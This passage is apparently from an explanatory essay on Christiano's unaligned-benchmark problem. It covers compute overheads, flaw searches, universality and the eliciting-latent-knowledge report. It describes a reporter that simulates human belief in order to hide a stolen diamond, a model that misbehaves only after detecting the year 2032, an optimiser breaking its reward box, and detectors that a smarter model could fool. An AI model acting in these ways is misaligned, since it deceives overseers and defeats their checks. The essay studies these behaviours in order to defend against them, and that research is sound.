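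A mix with a low expected loss can still contain dangerous policies, since it might fail catastrophically on some input one time in a thousand. Voting can remove this risk for yes-or-no questions. Lipton and Young's result implies that if some mix answers every 40-bit question correctly with a probability of at least 75%, there is a group of 223 policies whose majority is right on every question. But voting works less well for plans. Competent trading policies may hold quite different assets, and a majority vote on each trade could produce a portfolio that none of them would have chosen.

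### Smaller overseers

Amplification also requires many calls, but they don't all have to be full-size. Christiano suggested in a comment that copies of an n/2-bit policy might oversee the search for an n-bit policy. Copies of an n/4-bit policy would have overseen the search for the n/2-bit one, and so on. If c(U) is the same every time, the total cost is

n × c(U) + n/2 × c(U) + n/4 × c(U) + … < 2n × c(U).

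A policy of a million bits would take about 20 calls, which together would use less compute than two full-size calls. With the call for M, the total would be less than the compute of three full-size calls, compared with two for the benchmark, so the overhead would be below 1.5. Counting calls without regard to their size would have made the overhead look far too high.

The calculation assumes that the overseers don't make U more expensive to run. But U has to consult them whenever it scores a candidate. Suppose that running a policy takes time proportional to its length, and that k half-size overseers judge every response. If a response from the full-size candidate costs one unit, each overseer adds half a unit, and the cost rises from 1 to 1 + k/2. The smaller searches become cheaper for two reasons, because the strings are shorter and the policies run faster. Each therefore costs a quarter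 as much as the one above it, and the series adds up to 4/3. If running the candidate accounts for the whole cost of the benchmark's objective, the complete schedule costs

4/3 × (1 + k/2)

times as much as the benchmark's search for a policy. This is about 2.7 for two overseers and 68 for a hundred.

The overhead stays a constant factor if k is fixed, but it grows if harder tasks need more overseers. It could be much lower than these figures if the overseers judge only a sample of the responses, or if simulating the world takes far more compute than running policies. The schedule works only if a team of policies can judge a policy twice as long as any of them. Christiano thought it more likely that a solution would avoid anything like amplification.

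### What kind of question is alignment?

Wei Dai also classified five questions about alignment research other than how to build the benchmark and how to design an aligned AI. Two of the classes on his list start with "for every" instead of "there is". A co-NP question asks whether every x passes a fast check. A Π2P question asks whether for every x there is a y such that the pair passes, for example whether every design has a flaw. For three of the questions, Dai described how cryptographers deal with a similar problem.

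| Question | Dai's class | Counterpart in cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| How can one build an unaligned AI? | P, or at most NP | |
| Is this alleged flaw in a design real? | P | |
| Does this design have a flaw, or is it aligned? | NP or co-NP | Individual researchers find flaws; people trust a cipher after many have failed to break it |
| Which design is aligned? | Σ2P | The whole field takes part in contests |
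| Is aligned AI impossible? | Π2P | Unsolved |
| Is there an aligned design with a clear argument that it is aligned? | NP | |
| Is there a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible? | NP | |

Dai objected that Christiano was looking for a clear argument, when the real question was whether aligned AI is possible. He put the search for a clear argument in NP, because a person can look for one and check it. But aligned AI might be impossible even if no short argument could convince anyone of that. Dai concluded that it would probably be bad news if no design came with a clear argument for its safety.

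Christiano replied that it isn't obvious that NP questions are easier to solve than Σ2P questions. Both classes contain questions that nobody can solve, so in either case researchers depend on additional structure in the problem. Dai granted that this may be true of the raw compute, but he said it is also difficult for researchers to convince others that they have succeeded. Anyone can check a flaw in a cipher, but there is no such check for its security. Even a security proof often shows only that breaking the cipher would be as hard as a problem like factoring large numbers. People believe factoring is hard because many clever people have failed to find a fast method.

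Complexity classes apply to infinite families of questions, not to a single question such as whether aligned AI is possible. Dai's labels are an analogy, and they describe the evidence that would settle each question better than they describe how hard that evidence is to find. Some statements about every possible design have short proofs. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He showed how to construct, for any proposed predictor, a case that it gets wrong. A similar argument against aligned AI would settle the question without anyone examining the designs one by one. But cryptographers have found no such argument about fast ciphers, so Dai's pessimism has some basis.

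### What a proof of impossibility could look like

An impossibility proof for Opt might be based on the number of calls. It would need an exact definition of what the aligned agent has to achieve, a family of possible worlds in which the benchmark succeeds with two calls, and an argument that every method with a bounded number of full-size calls fails in at least one of those worlds.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) gives a similar result for games. Two players have N options each, and each has a box that instantly returns the best reply to any mixed strategy of the opponent. Even with these boxes, the players need on the order of √N steps to estimate the value of the game, ignoring logarithmic factors. For N = 2^40, this is about a million steps. The result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, because it limits what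 the players can learn through the boxes.

But it doesn't carry over to Opt. Hazan and Koren's players can only look up individual payoffs and ask for best replies, while Opt's users know the program that computes the payoffs and can submit any objective that refers to that program. This lets Fortnow and colleagues' method use a number of rounds that grows only in proportion to log N.

A result about Σ2P comes closer to the problem of finding a flawless policy. It concerns a random oracle, which is a huge table of coin flips that any program can consult. In *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits*, Rossman, Servedio and Tan (2015) proved that, with probability 1, each additional layer of "there is" and "for every" can settle new questions about such a table, so the sequence of classes that begins with NP and Σ2P never stops growing.

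The proof is about circuits. A "there is" corresponds to an OR gate, which needs only one of its inputs to be true, and a "for every" corresponds to an AND gate, which needs all of them. Rossman and colleagues construct a formula with d alternating layers of these gates. Unless it is enormous, any circuit with one layer fewer agrees with the formula on barely more than half of all inputs. To show this, they fix many input bits at random and merge groups of the others. This makes the shallower circuit very simple, while the formula keeps enough of its structure to remain difficult.

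If the coin flips determine which policies fail on which inputs, the theorem implies that no fast program can settle every question of the form "is there a policy that passes on every input?", even if it can ask an NP oracle many questions, each based on the earlier answers. If one could, the sequence of classes would stop growing at Σ2P. Rossman and colleagues note that Scott Aaronson had already proved that a random oracle separates this kind of repeated questioning from Π2P, which amounts to the same limit. Since the number of questions may grow polynomially, the limit applies even to designers who accept a polynomial slowdown. It doesn't contradict the results on mixes, because a mix only needs a low expected loss, and none of its policies has to be flawless.

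A proof of this kind would still not cover real policies. In a random table, a policy's behaviour on one input reveals nothing about its behaviour on any other, and there is no code to read. Real policies are programs that often respond similarly to similar inputs, and designers can restrict the search to programs that are easier to check. The theorem doesn't even prove that Σ2P is larger than NP when there is no table. Rossman and colleagues cite Ronald Book's proof that if the sequence of classes stops growing with a random table, it also stops without one, but nobody has proved the converse.

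The proof would also have to cover designers who never look for the policy with the best worst case. It would have to show that the failures of real policies don't follow a pattern that someone could write into an objective, like the serial numbers that reduced a trillion rounds to one call.

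## When the optimiser is a brute-force search

Designers who use Opt can't look inside it, and each full-size call takes as much compute as one of the benchmark's own. The last part of Christiano's post replaces this hypothetical optimiser with a brute-force search that anyone could write. The search tries every string and keeps the best, which takes 2^n evaluations of the objective instead of n. Christiano proposed building the unaligned benchmark with this search and asking whether an aligned agent could match it.

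Christiano called this benchmark terrible, but people could run it, because it doesn't depend on a device that probably can't exist. A computer that evaluates a billion billion policies a second could go through every 84-bit string in a year. Each string holds about as much information as ten characters of text. A computer ten times as fast could search strings only about three bits longer, so nobody will get a capable AI this way.

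### Why it should be easier

Christiano expected this rival to be easier to match, though still not trivially easy. Wei Dai asked why, since the two problems should be equally hard if designers have to treat both searches as black boxes. He suggested that they don't have to treat the slow one that way, and Christiano agreed. A brute-force search is a few lines of ordinary code, which designers can read and change. The code produces the next string, runs U on it and keeps it if it beats the best so far.

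For example, they can make the search keep the hundred best policies, which takes hardly any extra compute because the search evaluates every policy anyway. To get the same list from Opt, they would need a hundred calls, each with an objective that excludes the earlier winners. They could then test all hundred policies for flaws, although some of the runners-up may be near copies of the winner.

Christiano would regard a failure to align Opt as only slightly bad news for aligning machine learning, because local search may well be easier, but he would feel relatively pessimistic if nobody could match even the brute-force benchmark. He told Dai this was because each step of a local search is much like a small brute-force search, which tries several candidates and picks the best. A step that picks the best of 1,024 small changes to a model is an exhaustive search over ten bits, and a million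 such steps take about as many evaluations as one exhaustive search over 30 bits. It would be surprising if designers could align a long chain of such choices when they couldn't align a single one.

Christiano acknowledged that the long sequence of steps might help. The inference is also loose because the options differ. Someone who can't safely choose among 2^100 complete policies might still be able to choose safely among 1,024 small changes to a policy that already behaves well.

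### A thousand searches for ten bits

Dai's premise that the two searches are equally hard as black boxes is not quite right, because their prices differ. Under brute force every additional bit doubles the compute, so 1,024 searches over 90 bits take as much as one search over 100 bits:

2^10 × 2^90 = 2^100.

With Opt, the same 1,024 searches would take about 920 times as much compute as the single 100-bit search (1,024 × 90 / 100). An agent that makes the benchmark's two 100-bit searches and then 1,024 searches over 90 bits has an overhead of 1.5 under brute force and about 460 with Opt.

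Even Christiano's ideal, an overhead that approaches 1, allows many extra searches. Suppose the benchmark searches over all n-bit strings. An aligned agent can run the same search, plus n more over strings that are 2 × log₂ n bits shorter, and the extra searches increase the compute by only a fraction 1/n. For n = 1,024, the agent can run 1,024 extra searches over 1,004-bit strings with an overhead of about 1.001.

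Several methods that take too much compute with Opt become practical under brute force. In the earlier example, the reweighting method for finding a good mix of policies needed 25,000 rounds and had an overhead of at least 12,500. With brute force, 25,000 searches over 85 bits take about three quarters as much compute as one search over 100 bits. The series of half-size overseers would add almost no compute beyond what it takes to consult them.

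By the same arithmetic, a developer with a fixed budget must use shorter policies if their method needs 1,024 times as much compute as the benchmark. Under brute force, the policies must be ten bits shorter. With Opt, they must be 1/1,024 as long, which reduces a 100,000-bit policy to about 98 bits.

How much those ten bits matter depends on how the good policies are distributed among the strings. Suppose scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The best of 2^100 policies will then be about 11.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 2^90 about 10.9, a loss of roughly 5%. But if only one 100-bit policy works, like a password, a search that covers 1/1,024 as many strings will probably find nothing.

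Real programs are likely to fall in between. Ten bits can record ten yes-or-no decisions, such as which of ten markets a trading company should enter. A shorter policy loses little if it can work out these decisions from what it observes. Otherwise, the benchmark will enter the right markets and the aligned agent may not. The loss will often shrink as programs get longer, because ten bits are a large part of an 84-bit program but a tiny part of a million-bit one. The designers avoid this loss entirely if they still search for the policy at full length and use the shorter searches only to check it.

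### Rejecting bad policies early

Because the search is ordinary code, an objective can contain another search, so designers can look directly for the policy with the best worst case. The obvious method, running every policy on every input, takes far too much compute. Suppose policies and inputs are each ten bits long, so there are 1,024 of each, and only one policy behaves well on every input. This method then takes 1,048,576 evaluations, compared with 1,024 for a plain search that tests each policy on one known input.

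Most of that work is unnecessary, since one failure is enough to reject a policy. If the designers already knew a failing input for each bad policy, they could reject all 1,023 bad policies with one evaluation each. Confirming the good one would take another 1,024 evaluations, for a total of 2,047, about twice as many as the plain search.

Chess programs save work in the same way, with a technique called alpha-beta pruning. If a program has found a move that guarantees a draw, and then finds a reply to another move that would win for the opponent, it can drop the second move without looking at any other replies. The standard analysis is by Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. For a game with w possible moves in every position and a search that looks d moves ahead, they found that even the best case requires evaluating

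w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean that d/2 is rounded up in the first exponent and down in the second. Choosing a policy and then an input is like a game with two moves and 1,024 options for each, so the formula gives 2,047. No method that learns about policies only by running them can do better, because it has to run every bad policy at least once and the good one on every input.

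With n-bit policies and m-bit inputs, the minimum is 2^n + 2^m − 1. Long inputs are therefore a bigger problem for brute force than for Opt. If the inputs are 20 bits longer than the policies, confirming a single policy takes a million times as much compute as the whole plain search, whereas with Opt, 20 more bits would hardly matter. To stay within a constant factor, the designers would have to prove from the policy's code that it is safe, or check only inputs that some short program can produce.

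### Where the refutations come from

The best case may also be unattainable. Griffith (1976), in *Empirical Exploration of the Performance of the Alpha Beta Tree-Searching Heuristic*, pointed out that to reach it, a chess program would need the best move in every position beforehand, in which case it wouldn't need to search. Designers who already had a failing input for every bad policy would likewise have done most of the work. The table shows how many evaluations they need if they know less, but it leaves out the compute for finding and running a helper program.

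| What the designers have | Evaluations | Compared with a plain search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and they run every policy on every input | 1,048,576 | 1,024 times |
| Nothing, but they stop at each policy's first failure, and every bad policy fails on a different single input | about 525,000 | 513 times |
| A list of inputs that made earlier policies fail, which grows to 20 and covers every bad policy | at most about 42,000 | 41 times |
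| A helper program that names a failing input for all but ten bad policies | at most about 12,000 | 12 times |
| A helper program that names one for every bad policy | 2,047 | 2 times |

The list in the third row works like the counterexample loop, except that the search tries the known inputs on each new policy as it goes. The list helps if many policies share the same flaws.

Game-playing programs get their refutations from shallower searches. A program looks one move ahead, then two, then three, and stores the best move it finds in each position to try first next time. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well this works in three tournament programs, for chess, checkers and Othello. When a deeply searched position had a move that was enough to stop the search, the first move tried was enough over 90% of the time. In the least deeply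 searched positions, the rate was about 90% for chess and checkers and 75% for Othello. Plaat and colleagues also cite reports on four chess programs whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size.

These programs benefit from regularities in their games, since a reply that refutes one bad move often refutes another. *On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm* (Baudet, 1977) analyses games without such regularities, where the final positions have random values. In deep searches of these games, pruning reduces the effective number of moves per position from w to the order of w / ln w, whereas perfect move ordering reduces it to √w. For w = 1,024, these are about 148 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

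If policies have regularities that a program could learn, the designers could search for a helper program that reads a policy and finds an input on which the policy fails. Testing every 90-bit helper on a sample of 1,024 policies requires 2^100 tests, as many as a plain search over 100-bit policies. The designers would then apply the best helper to all 2^100 policies and check the surviving policy on every input. If the inputs are 100 bits long, and running a helper takes as long as running a policy, the procedure takes about five times as much compute as the plain search.

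This would work if each policy's failing input was its own serial number, because a very short program can copy a number, but not if a scrambling function hid the failing inputs, because no fast helper could find them. A helper that succeeded on the whole sample might also miss many of the other policies, and each miss could require as many evaluations as another plain search. The designers only have to confirm the highest-scoring policy that survives, so bad policies that score lower than the safe one don't matter. But the designers are worried about bad policies that outscore the safe one, and testing the helper on 1,024 policies can't show that it catches nearly all of them.

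### Speed-ups that also help the rival

One objection is that the rival's designers can modify the search too. Suppose a policy can earn between 0 and 1 point in each of 1,000 steps, and the best policy so far has earned 900. A policy that earns half a point per step has 100 points after 200 steps. It can earn at most 800 more, which wouldn't beat 900, so the search can drop it after a fifth of the simulation. If nearly all policies are like this, the benchmark needs only about a fifth as much compute.

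In the ten-bit example, an aligned search with a perfect helper took twice as many evaluations as the plain search. If the rival cuts its compute to a fifth by stopping evaluations early, and the aligned agent's designers can't do the same, the aligned search takes ten times as much compute as the rival. The designers could probably stop early when they measure reward, but not when they look for flaws, because a policy may behave well for 999 steps and do something catastrophic in the last.

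The benchmark has to stay fixed at two plain searches of 2^n evaluations each, even though the designers of the aligned agent may change their own search as they like. If the benchmark had to include every speed-up that anyone might discover, the problem would no longer be about brute force. The aligned agent would have to match the fastest possible search, and nobody knows how fast that is. A design that matched the benchmark might later fall short because somebody had published a better algorithm.

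But the fixed benchmark creates a loophole. If the designers discovered a general search method a million times faster than brute force, they could waste nearly all of that speed-up on an inefficient alignment scheme and still match the benchmark. A rival with the same method would be far ahead. A proposed solution should therefore come with a second figure, the overhead once the rival has adopted every speed-up the aligned agent uses. Early rejection of unsafe policies does well on this measure because it speeds up a check that the rival doesn't make. Neither figure accounts for undiscovered speed-ups, so matching the brute-force benchmark would not prove that an aligned agent could compete in practice.

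### With unlimited computation

An older question sets no limit on compute. In *AI alignment topics*, a list of research directions for a funding programme, Christiano asked whether one could design an aligned AI given plausible AI capabilities, or given more exotic resources such as a hypercomputer. A hypercomputer is an imaginary machine that can finish computations no ordinary computer could.

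MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose many of its research problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. Its post *MIRI's Approach* gives the example of programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, but people do know in principle how to write one that maximises a score coming out of an indestructible box. It would treat every possible program, up to some limit of complexity, as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and choose the actions that the rest predict will produce the highest score. The unaligned benchmark is a simpler version of the same idea. If the box is destructible, the best plan is probably to break it open and change the score.

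To measure the amount of diamond, the computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world, because it doesn't receive the amount as a score from outside. But a model found by exhaustive search is an opaque program with nothing labelled as carbon, and more computing power doesn't solve this.

MIRI draws an analogy with the history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching through every possible continuation. That search is far too slow to be practical, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but someone who knew as little as Poe would not have been ready to write a practical program. *MIRI's Approach* concludes that people who can't say how to solve a problem even with a Jupiter-sized computer are probably missing important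 concepts.

Unlimited computing power can also make a problem too easy. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With enough compute, the agent could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But this works only if the agent is larger than its successor, so the solution doesn't show how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself.

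Running every policy on every input is a similar shortcut. Designers with unlimited compute can do this, so they never have to work out where refutations come from. Limiting the agent to a constant multiple of the benchmark's compute rules out this shortcut, even though the benchmark may already take more compute than anyone will ever have. With 100-bit policies and 100-bit inputs, the full check takes 2^100 times as much compute as a plain search for a policy.

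A solution within a constant factor would also work with unlimited compute, so a problem that is unsolved with unlimited compute is unsolved here too. The diamond example is one such problem. The evaluation counts above all assume that a program can tell whether a policy has behaved badly on a given input, and a larger computer doesn't help anyone write that program.

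## Getting out what the optimised policy knows

A policy's behaviour would be easier to judge with access to what the policy has worked out. Suppose the trading company's policy buys a warehouse in an obscure port, and the owners can't tell whether this is a shrewd investment or the first step towards something they would forbid. Since the policy earns so much, its code must somehow reflect facts about shipping, prices and people. Christiano hoped to use Opt to find a second policy, π+, that answers questions using everything the reward-seeking policy π knows. The designers would ask π+ for the best thing to do in each situation and follow its advice instead of running π.

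### A policy that answers questions

The proposal needs four things to be true:

1. Somebody can write an objective that rewards π+ for answers that reflect everything π knows.
2. A policy that gives such answers exists, and it is only slightly more complex than π.
3. The answers include what π knows about gaining influence, so following them works about as well as running π.
4. π+ knows enough about what people want to stay open to correction.

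If π+ has all of π's knowledge, it should be able to recommend the warehouse and explain that ships are about to change their routes. It should also know a lot about people, because a policy that wins political allies has to predict what they want. But π has the same knowledge and uses it only to earn reward. Whether π+ uses it to warn the owners about a purchase they would regret depends on the objective.

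The search for π+ takes less compute because π+ must be only slightly more complex than π. Suppose π has a million bits, and π+ adds a 10,000-bit program that turns π's internal workings into answers. If the designers search for all of π+ from scratch, they need a third full-size call, and the overhead is about 1.5. If they keep π fixed and search only for the addition, the call takes 1% as much compute as the search for π, provided that the objective is no slower to run. The overhead is then about 1.005, close to Christiano's ideal. With brute force, keeping π fixed saves even more compute, because the search for a ten-bit addition then takes only 1,024 evaluations. Keeping π fixed doesn't help if the addition has to be longer than π.

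### What a policy knows

Christiano uses "everything π knows" to mean roughly what an ideal Bayesian would believe after learning that π earns a high reward, though he concedes that the phrase is imprecise. A Bayesian assigns each hypothesis a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence.

Consider a chess program that nearly always wins. In some position it gives up a knight for no visible gain, and an observer's own analysis puts the chance that this move wins at 10%. Suppose so strong a program would play the move 90% of the time if it wins, but only 1% of the time if it doesn't. The observer should now believe that the move wins with a probability of

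(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

The observer has learned something from the program without understanding the move. Only things that contributed to the program's success can be learned this way. If its code also contained a list of past world champions, its victories would not be a reason to trust the list. Christiano expects the update to be simpler when π is the result of actual optimisation, as it is with Opt, because the Bayesian then also knows that no other policy of the same length scores higher.

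The definition is harder to apply to a program that classifies images. Suppose a search finds a 100-bit program that correctly tells dogs from cats in all 1,000 pictures. There are 2^100 programs of this length, and each would have a 2^−1000 chance of getting every picture right by guessing. The expected number of programs that succeed by luck is therefore 2^−900, so the program found must rely on some real regularity, and the Bayesian can expect it to do well on similar pictures.

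But the program may also compute an internal number that is high whenever a picture contains a certain curve typical of dogs. One could say that the program believes the curve is there. Its success is good evidence for the label "dog", but not for the claim that this number represents a curve rather than, say, an ear. To learn everything the program knows, the Bayesian would also have to work out what the number represents.

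### Better informed than any simpler program

Christiano tried to make this demand precise in *Towards formalizing universality*, a few months before the toy problem. He required a question-answering system A to be better informed than some computation C. People find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so they ascribe beliefs to it from its behaviour. They might assume that a chess program is trying to win and conclude that it values a pawn at three turns, or assume that it is trying to play like a human and infer what it believes about humans. A program that outputs 1 for 113,327, and would have output 0 if the number were not prime, in some sense knows that the number is prime.

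A has to compete with every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. An ascription is reasonable only if it doesn't do the hard work itself, so a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't count as knowing the theorems that happen to be true. Christiano calls this the most informal part of the definition.

The next step is to compare the two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that A's estimate of every quantity be closer to the truth. Even someone who learns a true fact will change some estimates for the worse, for example by expecting a delay on hearing that it is snowing when the train is in fact on time. Christiano instead asks whom a judge would trust. A's beliefs dominate C's if

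E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every X and every Φ, where

- E is what the judge expects;
- X is any quantity with a limited range;
- E_A[X] is A's estimate of X, and E_C[X] would be the estimate ascribed to C;
- Φ is any reasonably simple piece of information about A's and C's estimates.

The left side is the judge's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is what the judge then expects A's estimate to be. Suppose X is the number of ships that will enter the port next month. A's estimate is 300, and C's behaviour implies 700. If A dominates C, a judge who learns both numbers expects 300. If the judge instead expects 400, then in the judge's view C's behaviour reflects something that A's estimate leaves out.

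A epistemically dominates C if it dominates C for every reasonable ascription. A judge then doesn't expect C to fool A. For example, C might propose a computer design with a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take control. If C has good reason to think the flaw will work, A knows about it too. C could still succeed by luck, and somebody who picks from a huge number of computations may well pick a lucky one. Christiano therefore requires A to dominate the whole process, including the selection. For Opt, this means C has to be the entire search, not just the policy it returns.

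A commenter pointed out that the equation also requires A to know even a random number the judge has just thought of, because otherwise the judge would trust their own memory over A's estimate. A debate that Alice judges can therefore be universal from Paul's point of view only if Paul believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano considered this a defect of the definition and hoped for a better one based on justified belief, but saw no immediate way to find it.

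### How much larger A may be

No single A can dominate every computation, because some computation will always be more sophisticated than A. Christiano therefore considers a family of systems, A[C], which grows with C, and calls the family universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. A[C] should be only slightly more powerful than C, just as a general-purpose computer can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. In a comment, he described the kind of result he wanted for an idealised tree of humans who pass questions to one another and receive the best possible advice. For some constant k, such a tree with a budget of k × n should dominate any tree with a budget of n. The overhead would then be a constant factor, but he presented this as an aim, not a theorem.

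In the idealised version of universality, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and a perfect optimiser finds whatever A needs. One of Christiano's candidates for A suits Opt well. It uses two functions supplied by a team of humans. Info(a, Q) scores how much a string of advice a helps with a question Q, and Answer(Q, a) answers Q using that advice. A[C] finds the a with the highest Info score, where a may be about as long as C's description, and returns the team's answer. This takes one call to Opt per question. If each call uses as much compute as one of the benchmark's, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has an overhead of at least 500. A search for π+ would avoid these repeated calls, because a single policy answers all the questions.

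In the practical version, A also gets C as a hint. A might inspect a record of C's computation, or designers might train A and C together so that they share internal workings. Opt's users can read the code of the policy they receive, but they have no record of the search. Christiano didn't expect a practical system to be universal unless its idealised counterpart was. He also thought none of his practical suggestions would work without further ideas.

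### From axioms to atoms

He tested the idea on programs that a search had selected because they predict well. A is now a large team of humans who can see the data the search used.

The easiest case is a program that reasons from explicit rules. Suppose it predicts poker hands using the rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he bluffs. The team gives this rule a prior probability of one in a thousand. The rule should predict 80% of Bob's hands correctly if it is true, and 50% if it is false. If it predicts 48 of 60 hands correctly, Bayes' theorem raises its probability to 99%. The team can then follow the program's deductions and reach every belief it has.

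Other programs make predictions by simulating a physical situation. The team can again conclude that the simulated laws of motion are accurate because they predict well. But suppose the program simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation contains the answer to whether Alice is angry, but it consists only of the positions and movements of more than 10^27 atoms. The team needs what Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis, a rule that translates facts about atoms into facts about people. It can test candidate rules against things it already knows, such as what Alice said aloud. Christiano hopes that finding the rule is not much harder than finding the physics, since physics that explains people's behaviour must already encode part of the connection. He offers no proof of this, so the argument is incomplete at this step.

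It is even less secure for programs that reason in ways nobody recognises. Christiano imagines one that forecasts the stock market by filling in a table. Each row and column stands for a proposition, though nobody has labelled which, and each entry is the probability that the two propositions are both true. Of all the tables whose entries obey the laws of probability, the program picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from the whole table, and reads its forecast from the first cell.

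The team can easily learn that the forecasts are good, but to learn the rest it has to guess what each row means. Christiano hopes the correct labels would explain both why the entries obey the rules and why the forecasts succeed. A Bayesian would prefer this single explanation to two separate ones. There may also be a mathematical argument for why the procedure works, but it could be much harder to find than the program, and he doesn't expect every successful method to have such an argument. He called the discussion speculative and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that covered such cases.

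### Honest reporters and human simulators

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned the search for the right translation into a research problem. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor, much like the benchmark's M, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and a search picks a plan whose forecast people like. One such plan lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor must have taken the picture into account to forecast the image correctly. The designers want to train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

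Christiano and colleagues allow only a little more compute than it takes to train the unaligned benchmark, and ideally the extra compute grows more slowly than the benchmark's. The finished model must run about as fast as the benchmark, do the original task about as well, and never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear-cut cases like the missing diamond.

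The obvious method, training the reporter on situations that people understand, does not ensure that it stays honest in the others, because two different reporters do equally well in this training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when something fools the person, which is when the designers need the truth.

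A perfect optimiser can make this worse. Suppose people label 10,000 situations and get one wrong. The direct translator matches 9,999 labels and the human simulator matches all 10,000, so Opt will never return the direct translator. If people make no mistakes, the two tie, and Opt could still return the simulator instead of the honest translator.

Christiano and colleagues tried many ways to break the tie and looked for a counterexample to each. The table lists six of these attempts.

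| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Let people plan deceptions and label them | The planner knows about a trick that an observer would miss | A reporter can check for every trick that humans could think of, and still miss those they can't understand |
| Use AI assistants to teach people more | People can label more sophisticated tricks | Training may acquire knowledge with far less compute than any science that people can follow |
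| Find the most predictive model that people could adopt | People keep up with the predictor on the same budget | The best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond |
| Prefer short reporters | A translator doesn't need a complete model of a human | If the predictor is large enough, the translation is longer than the model of a human |
| Prefer fast reporters | A translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | In a predictor with 10^13 variables, looking things up may take longer than simulating a human |
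| Compare answers across many situations | A false story is hard to keep consistent | A reporter can learn to pass whatever checks people apply |

The limit on compute rules out relying on AI-assisted science alone. With unlimited compute, people might eventually learn everything the predictor knows, but an unaligned rival would be far ahead by then. The case against short reporters also directly threatens π+. In what Christiano and colleagues consider the worst case, the translation is more complex than the predictor, and a π+ that needed such a translation would not be only slightly more complex than π. They are more hopeful about speed, because the translator can reuse work the predictor must do anyway, but they leave open whether some set of questions would make honesty the fastest strategy.

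Christiano and colleagues also give a rough sketch of how plain answers about the world could keep an AI correctable. People would judge only the near future, such as whether they will be safe and fed over the next 24 hours, and choose which future version of themselves should make the next decision. That person would choose a successor the same way, and the AI would take the actions that the last person in the chain preferred. Nobody would have to say today what a good distant future looks like, and the AI would not have to answer questions about it. The sketch leaves several difficulties unresolved.

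No proposal in the report works in the worst case. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues (2026) formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how an agent's information and decisions connect to the rest of the world.

### Explanations instead of answers

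ARC no longer pursues most of the approaches in the 2021 report, according to its own overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. It now looks for explanations of how a network produces its outputs. Each explanation is written in a formal language and may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm takes the explanation as input and estimates how the network behaves.

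The main use would be to estimate the probability of rare disasters. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would practically never reveal this. *Competing with sampling* (2025), an ARC post, shows how knowledge of a network's structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10^−18, and measuring this directly would take about 10^18 random tests. Someone who knows that the events are independent can estimate each separately, with about three million tests in total.

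ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling, using at most a constant multiple of the compute. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of weights. Sampling means running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so an ε of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs. The estimator has to be this accurate on average over many random questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply contain the answer.

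The estimator must also deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose it runs a network on 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets a 1 every time, but its explanation predicts an average of 0 and doesn't account for the ones. It should then answer 100/2^n, whereas sampling alone would give 1. ARC has not formally defined this requirement, but expects that an estimator that meets it and never does worse than sampling will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

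An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so another version of the conjecture is that finding it takes at most a constant factor more time than training the network. *Competing with sampling* considers the case in which explaining takes as long as training, and calls this an alignment tax of 100%, which corresponds to an overhead of 2. The conjecture allows a much larger constant, and the 100% figure leaves out the additional training needed to remove the flaws. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) refers to a "manageable alignment tax" but gives no figure.

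So far ARC has shown that such estimates can work in simple cases. In 2025 it had a method that matches sampling at estimating how much of a space lies on the chosen side of every one of several random flat cuts. It also extended the method to other problems, including how often a random logical formula is true. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates that are significantly better than sampling for a simple kind of layered network with wide layers. But these networks have random weights, so they contain no knowledge from training, and extending the method to trained networks is still work in progress.

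Opt's owners would have less use for these estimates, because a flaw search finds even the rarest bad input. They lack a program that recognises bad behaviour, which ARC's scheme also requires. *Competing with sampling* suggests a detector made of several AI models that investigate each output together. It concedes that a smarter model could fool the detector, and mostly leaves this problem aside.

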